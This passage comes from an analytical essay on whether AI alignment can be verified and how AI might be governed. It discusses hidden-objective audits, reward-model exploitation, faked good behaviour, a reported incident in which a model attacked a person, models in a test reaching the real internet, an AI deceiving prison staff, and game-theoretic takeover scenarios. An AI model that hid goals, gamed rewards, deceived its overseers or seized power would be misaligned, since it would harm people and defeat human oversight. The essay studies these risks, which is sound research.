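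One way to check whether inspection works is to hide a goal in a model and see whether other people can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, by exploiting that system's supposed quirks. The training data included documents describing these quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit even some quirks that it had encountered only in these documents.

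Four teams who didn't know the goal then examined the model. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find the goal.

This is good evidence against the idea that hidden goals are always undetectable, but the search was easier than a real one would be. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents about it. The goal also affected ordinary answers, whereas a goal that stayed dormant until a model gained power might not. When nobody has planted a goal, there is also no known answer to check the results against, so a team can't rule out having missed a goal, even if it has already found one.

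OpenAI researchers studied a case closer to misalignment that arises by itself in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025). Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, sometimes start misbehaving on unrelated subjects, although nobody trained them to. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a feature, associated with morally dubious characters in text, that became more active after such training. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better.

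In some of the models, this feature became more active before OpenAI's main behavioural test detected any misalignment. Inspection can therefore find a warning sign before a model visibly misbehaves, as it would need to do to catch hidden misalignment. But the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already seen this kind of misalignment in other models. A kind that no one had seen before would be much harder to recognise.

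### From safe tests to real power

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming was criticised by Belrose and Pope, discusses the gap between tests and situations where an AI has real power. He distinguishes safe inputs, on which a misbehaving AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, from dangerous ones, on which it would have a real chance to seize control. Developers can make many mistakes on safe inputs and learn from them, but the AI has to behave well on dangerous inputs the first time. Carlsmith describes the problem much as Arvan does, but thinks people may be able to solve it.

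His plan is to get an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it isn't faking its good behaviour there. Once developers have ruled out faking, the AI is no longer trying to mislead them, but they still have to predict how it will behave in a new kind of situation. To improve their predictions about dangerous inputs, they can study how its behaviour carries over between many safe situations. For example, they might train a model on tasks with little responsibility and see whether it behaves as well on tasks with more.

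The July incident let UK AISI make a rare comparison between Mythos 5's conduct towards a real person and its conduct in simulations. The model attacked in both. The replays began when the model was already about to attack, so they aren't an independent check, but the 100 new scenarios didn't start from that run.

Any pattern that researchers found this way would also fit a rule that makes an exception when the model has real power. Carlsmith hopes that developers can learn enough about how training shapes behaviour to make such an exception unlikely. The most difficult part is ruling out faking. Santos-Grueiro's theorem suggests that behaviour alone won't be enough to do this for models that recognise tests, so Carlsmith's plan probably depends on inspection working on models whose goals nobody planted.

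## Policing and deterrence in place of verified alignment

Instead of verifying alignment, Arvan proposes relying on the "police, military and social practices" that keep people in line. He says this in one sentence at the end of his Scientific American piece, claiming that nothing else can produce "adequately aligned" behaviour. He names no law, agency or penalty, and doesn't say whether the police would act against the model, the company that built it or the person using it.

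According to the episode description for a podcast interview two months later, Ethical Machines' *AI is Uncontrollable* (2025), people can't know how an AI will act once deployed, just as they can't know how their children will act after leaving home, so they should never give an AI more control than they would give an individual person. This rule is imprecise, since societies give a shop assistant and a president very different amounts of control, and it doesn't cover what a million copies of one AI may do together. But it would limit the damage a model could do, whether or not the model was aligned.

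### Three kinds of moral machine

Two years before the op-ed, Arvan gave reasons to doubt that AI can be governed like people. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), he divides the moral machines that developers might build into three kinds and argues that each brings its own dangers.

"Inhuman" agents follow moral rules without understanding them as people do. Arvan imagines an AI that satisfies human preferences except those for making others suffer, and that defines suffering as visible distress. Such an AI might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending misbehaving children to their rooms.

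"Better-human" agents reason somewhat like people but lack faults such as selfishness. Arvan fears that removing one fault could magnify another and produce a zealot. His example is Thanos, the film villain who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably.

"Human-like" AI agents have a human moral psychology, including human temptations. They might also be persons with rights, in which case neither humans nor the agents would be entitled to dominate the other, though both might want to.

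Policing and deterrence, the op-ed's remedy, best suit AI with a human-like psychology. Arvan says in the 2022 paper that people need laws because they aren't saints. He thinks morality grows out of prudence, as people learn that treating others unfairly tends to hurt them in the long run. An AI with a similar psychology might learn the same lesson. LLMs fit this description imperfectly because, although they learn from human writing, they don't obviously need what punishment takes from people, such as freedom and company.

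In the paper, Arvan also sets a condition that he leaves out of the op-ed. He follows David Hume and John Rawls in arguing that justice is realistic only among parties with roughly similar needs and powers, so that none can dominate the rest. Dictators tend to fall eventually because no human is vastly superior to all the others. A far more capable AI would upset this balance, and he concludes that it might then be impossible to give either side an incentive not to enslave or exterminate the other. If so, the op-ed's remedy would fail against the systems that worry him most.

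Arvan considers capping the AI's abilities, confining it, enhancing people so they can keep up with it, and mass surveillance. He says enhancing people could start an arms race, and the other measures might wrong an AI that was a person. That last objection doesn't apply to an AI that isn't a person. The podcast rule looks like a cap on the AI's abilities. Deterrence would then depend on the cap, because penalties work only while people are strong enough to impose them.

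### Predicting the response to a penalty

By Arvan's own reasoning, no amount of experience could show that deterrence will keep working. Suppose a model misbehaves in a thousand different ways, and each time a penalty makes it stop. This record fits the rule "avoid whatever brings a penalty" and the rule "avoid whatever brings a penalty until nobody can impose one" equally well. Realigning a model that has misbehaved raises the same problem, because developers would have to check that the retraining had worked, and Arvan says they can't.

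Arvan could reply that penalties only have to work often enough, and that nobody has to prove they always will. That is a sensible standard, but developers can then apply it to safety tests too. If a probable forecast is good enough for policing, it's hard to see why it should count for nothing in alignment research.

His remedy is stronger where it doesn't depend on such forecasts. Societies limit the harm people do without verifying their motives. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer doesn't have to know which employees are honest, and a locked cell holds a prisoner even if he doesn't fear prison. In the same way, a model with no route to a power grid's controls can't shut the grid down, whatever rule it has learned.

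These measures still require predictions about locks, permissions and the model's abilities, but not about its goals. They also make AI agents less useful, because people build agents largely to give them access to things. And someone has to set the limits up properly. In UK AISI's July 2026 test, models that were supposed to attack a simulated network could also reach the real internet.

### What an AI has to lose

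Whether a threat deters depends on what the offender stands to lose. Say that an AI's attempt to seize power has a probability *q* of succeeding, that success would gain it *G*, and that failure would cost it *L* compared with behaving well. On average, the attempt pays if:

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

For most people *L* is large, because they would lose their liberty, job and perhaps family. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a misaligned AI would have almost nothing to lose. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, and a company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. If the AI already expects this, a threat of punishment can't make it worse off. If *L* is zero, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

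Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore, each side gets 3,000 points, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on their order, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

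Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs something to lose by granting them rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power to use for its own goals. In a second model, a permanent attack on a peaceful opponent earns 10 points once, while honest trade earns each side 4 points a round, so three rounds of trade earn 12. Courts can punish AIs that have property and freedoms by taking these away. Salib and Goldstein want penalties to reflect how much a violation would have helped the AI gain ungovernable power, because many steps towards such power would do no immediate harm.

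This account of deterrence is much better developed than Arvan's, but it has weak points. Even with trade, each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. A powerful enough AI might also stop needing anything from people, and Salib and Goldstein discuss ways to prevent this. Their argument also assumes a future AI that plans ahead and pursues its goals rationally, whereas a present-day model fixated on finishing its current task may ignore a penalty that would come next month.

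Copying also makes AI systems harder to deter. Prison works partly because a person has only one body, whereas shutting down one copy of a model leaves the others running. The threat of shutdown may not deter a copy whose only goal is some outcome in the world, as long as another copy can keep pursuing it. Salib and Goldstein discuss a global "kill switch" that could stop every copy. They admit it may be infeasible but point out that even an unreliable switch would raise the expected penalty for an attack.

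Copying also gives the authorities advantages they don't have with human suspects. A developer can retrain or withdraw all the copies it controls at once, and investigators can replay an incident from a saved point, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.

### Building obedience in

Some legal scholars would rather not depend on an AI's fear of punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. An AI agent loyal only to its user would lack even that motive, since the law can't punish it. It would have reason to obey only when breaking the law might get the user into trouble.

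They give the example of an AI that runs a prison and tricks the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could have sued a human warden. But the law doesn't count the AI as a person, the staff acted in good faith, and the state may be immune, so the prisoner may have nobody to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design AI agents to obey the law, much as company law builds obedience into corporations through their charters and their directors' duties. They doubt that penalties after the fact would be enough when the stakes are high, because violations may be hard to detect, causes may be hard to prove and some companies could not pay. They therefore propose requiring agents to reach a minimum score in an evaluation before taking on certain government roles. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must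 Follow the Law*, call it essential to verify obedience before giving agents such power.

Arvan's argument applies directly to this proposal, since an agent with a perfect score might obey the law only until it got the job. But leaving out the evaluation would be worse, because the authorities would then have to catch a lawless agent after it had started the job, when by Arvan's account it may be too late.

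### Replacing LLMs or pausing them

Others who doubt that anyone can control LLMs have proposed very different remedies. In *LLMs*, Gary Marcus (2025), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, cites a list of AI failures that Arvan had compiled a few weeks earlier and agrees that there is no end in sight. Marcus sees four options. He has almost no hope that continuing to improve LLMs will work, thinks nobody has the patience to shut them down until someone solves the problems, and expects technology companies to block efforts to hold them accountable for major harms. That leaves building different systems that actually follow instructions, which he says few people want to fund.

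Part of Arvan's argument assumes that people have to infer what a model has learned. That part might not apply if engineers wrote a system's rules in a form they could read, because there would be less to infer. But a perfectly readable rule can still have terrible results, as Arvan's example of the AI that frees prisoners shows.

In an earlier Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, called for a global pause on developing the most advanced models. Hunt argued that safety measures can only be probabilistic and that a superintelligent AI would exploit any gap. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that solutions are either good enough or not. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed with Hunt that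 only probabilistic solutions exist, but thought that research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Hunt suggested that an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

A pause follows more naturally from Arvan's premises than policing does. If nobody can find out whether a powerful model is safe until it causes harm, the obvious precaution is not to build one. Governments would find it very difficult to deter companies and other governments from breaking the pause, but they have long experience of deterring people and none of deterring superintelligent software.

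### Laws that bind developers

As of December 2026, American law on the most advanced models is much more modest. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which lists these as the law's main provisions. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

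New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit requirements don't start until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, developers above the same revenue threshold must pay for an independent audit every year, which neither of the other states requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those fines would be 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, so they alone are unlikely to deter much.

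All three laws place duties on developers rather than models. This avoids having to work out what an AI fears, since companies have money and reputations to lose. But the laws rely partly on the assessments that Arvan distrusts. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. If Arvan is right, a company could run every test it had promised, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. The clean audit might then add to the false confidence he warns about.

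The laws could still do some good. Without knowing what a company's model has learned, an auditor can find out whether the company kept its promises, and a whistleblower can reveal that managers ignored a warning. Officials can learn from incident reports about a failure that no test predicted, in time to prevent it from happening again, but the reports would be no use after a failure that permanently ended human control.

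A cap on how much control a model may have would fit Arvan's argument better, because it wouldn't depend on the model passing a test. A legislature could, for instance, forbid companies from putting an AI in sole charge of a power grid. The duties in these three laws include no such cap, but a developer could write one into its own safety framework, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could check whether the company had kept to it.
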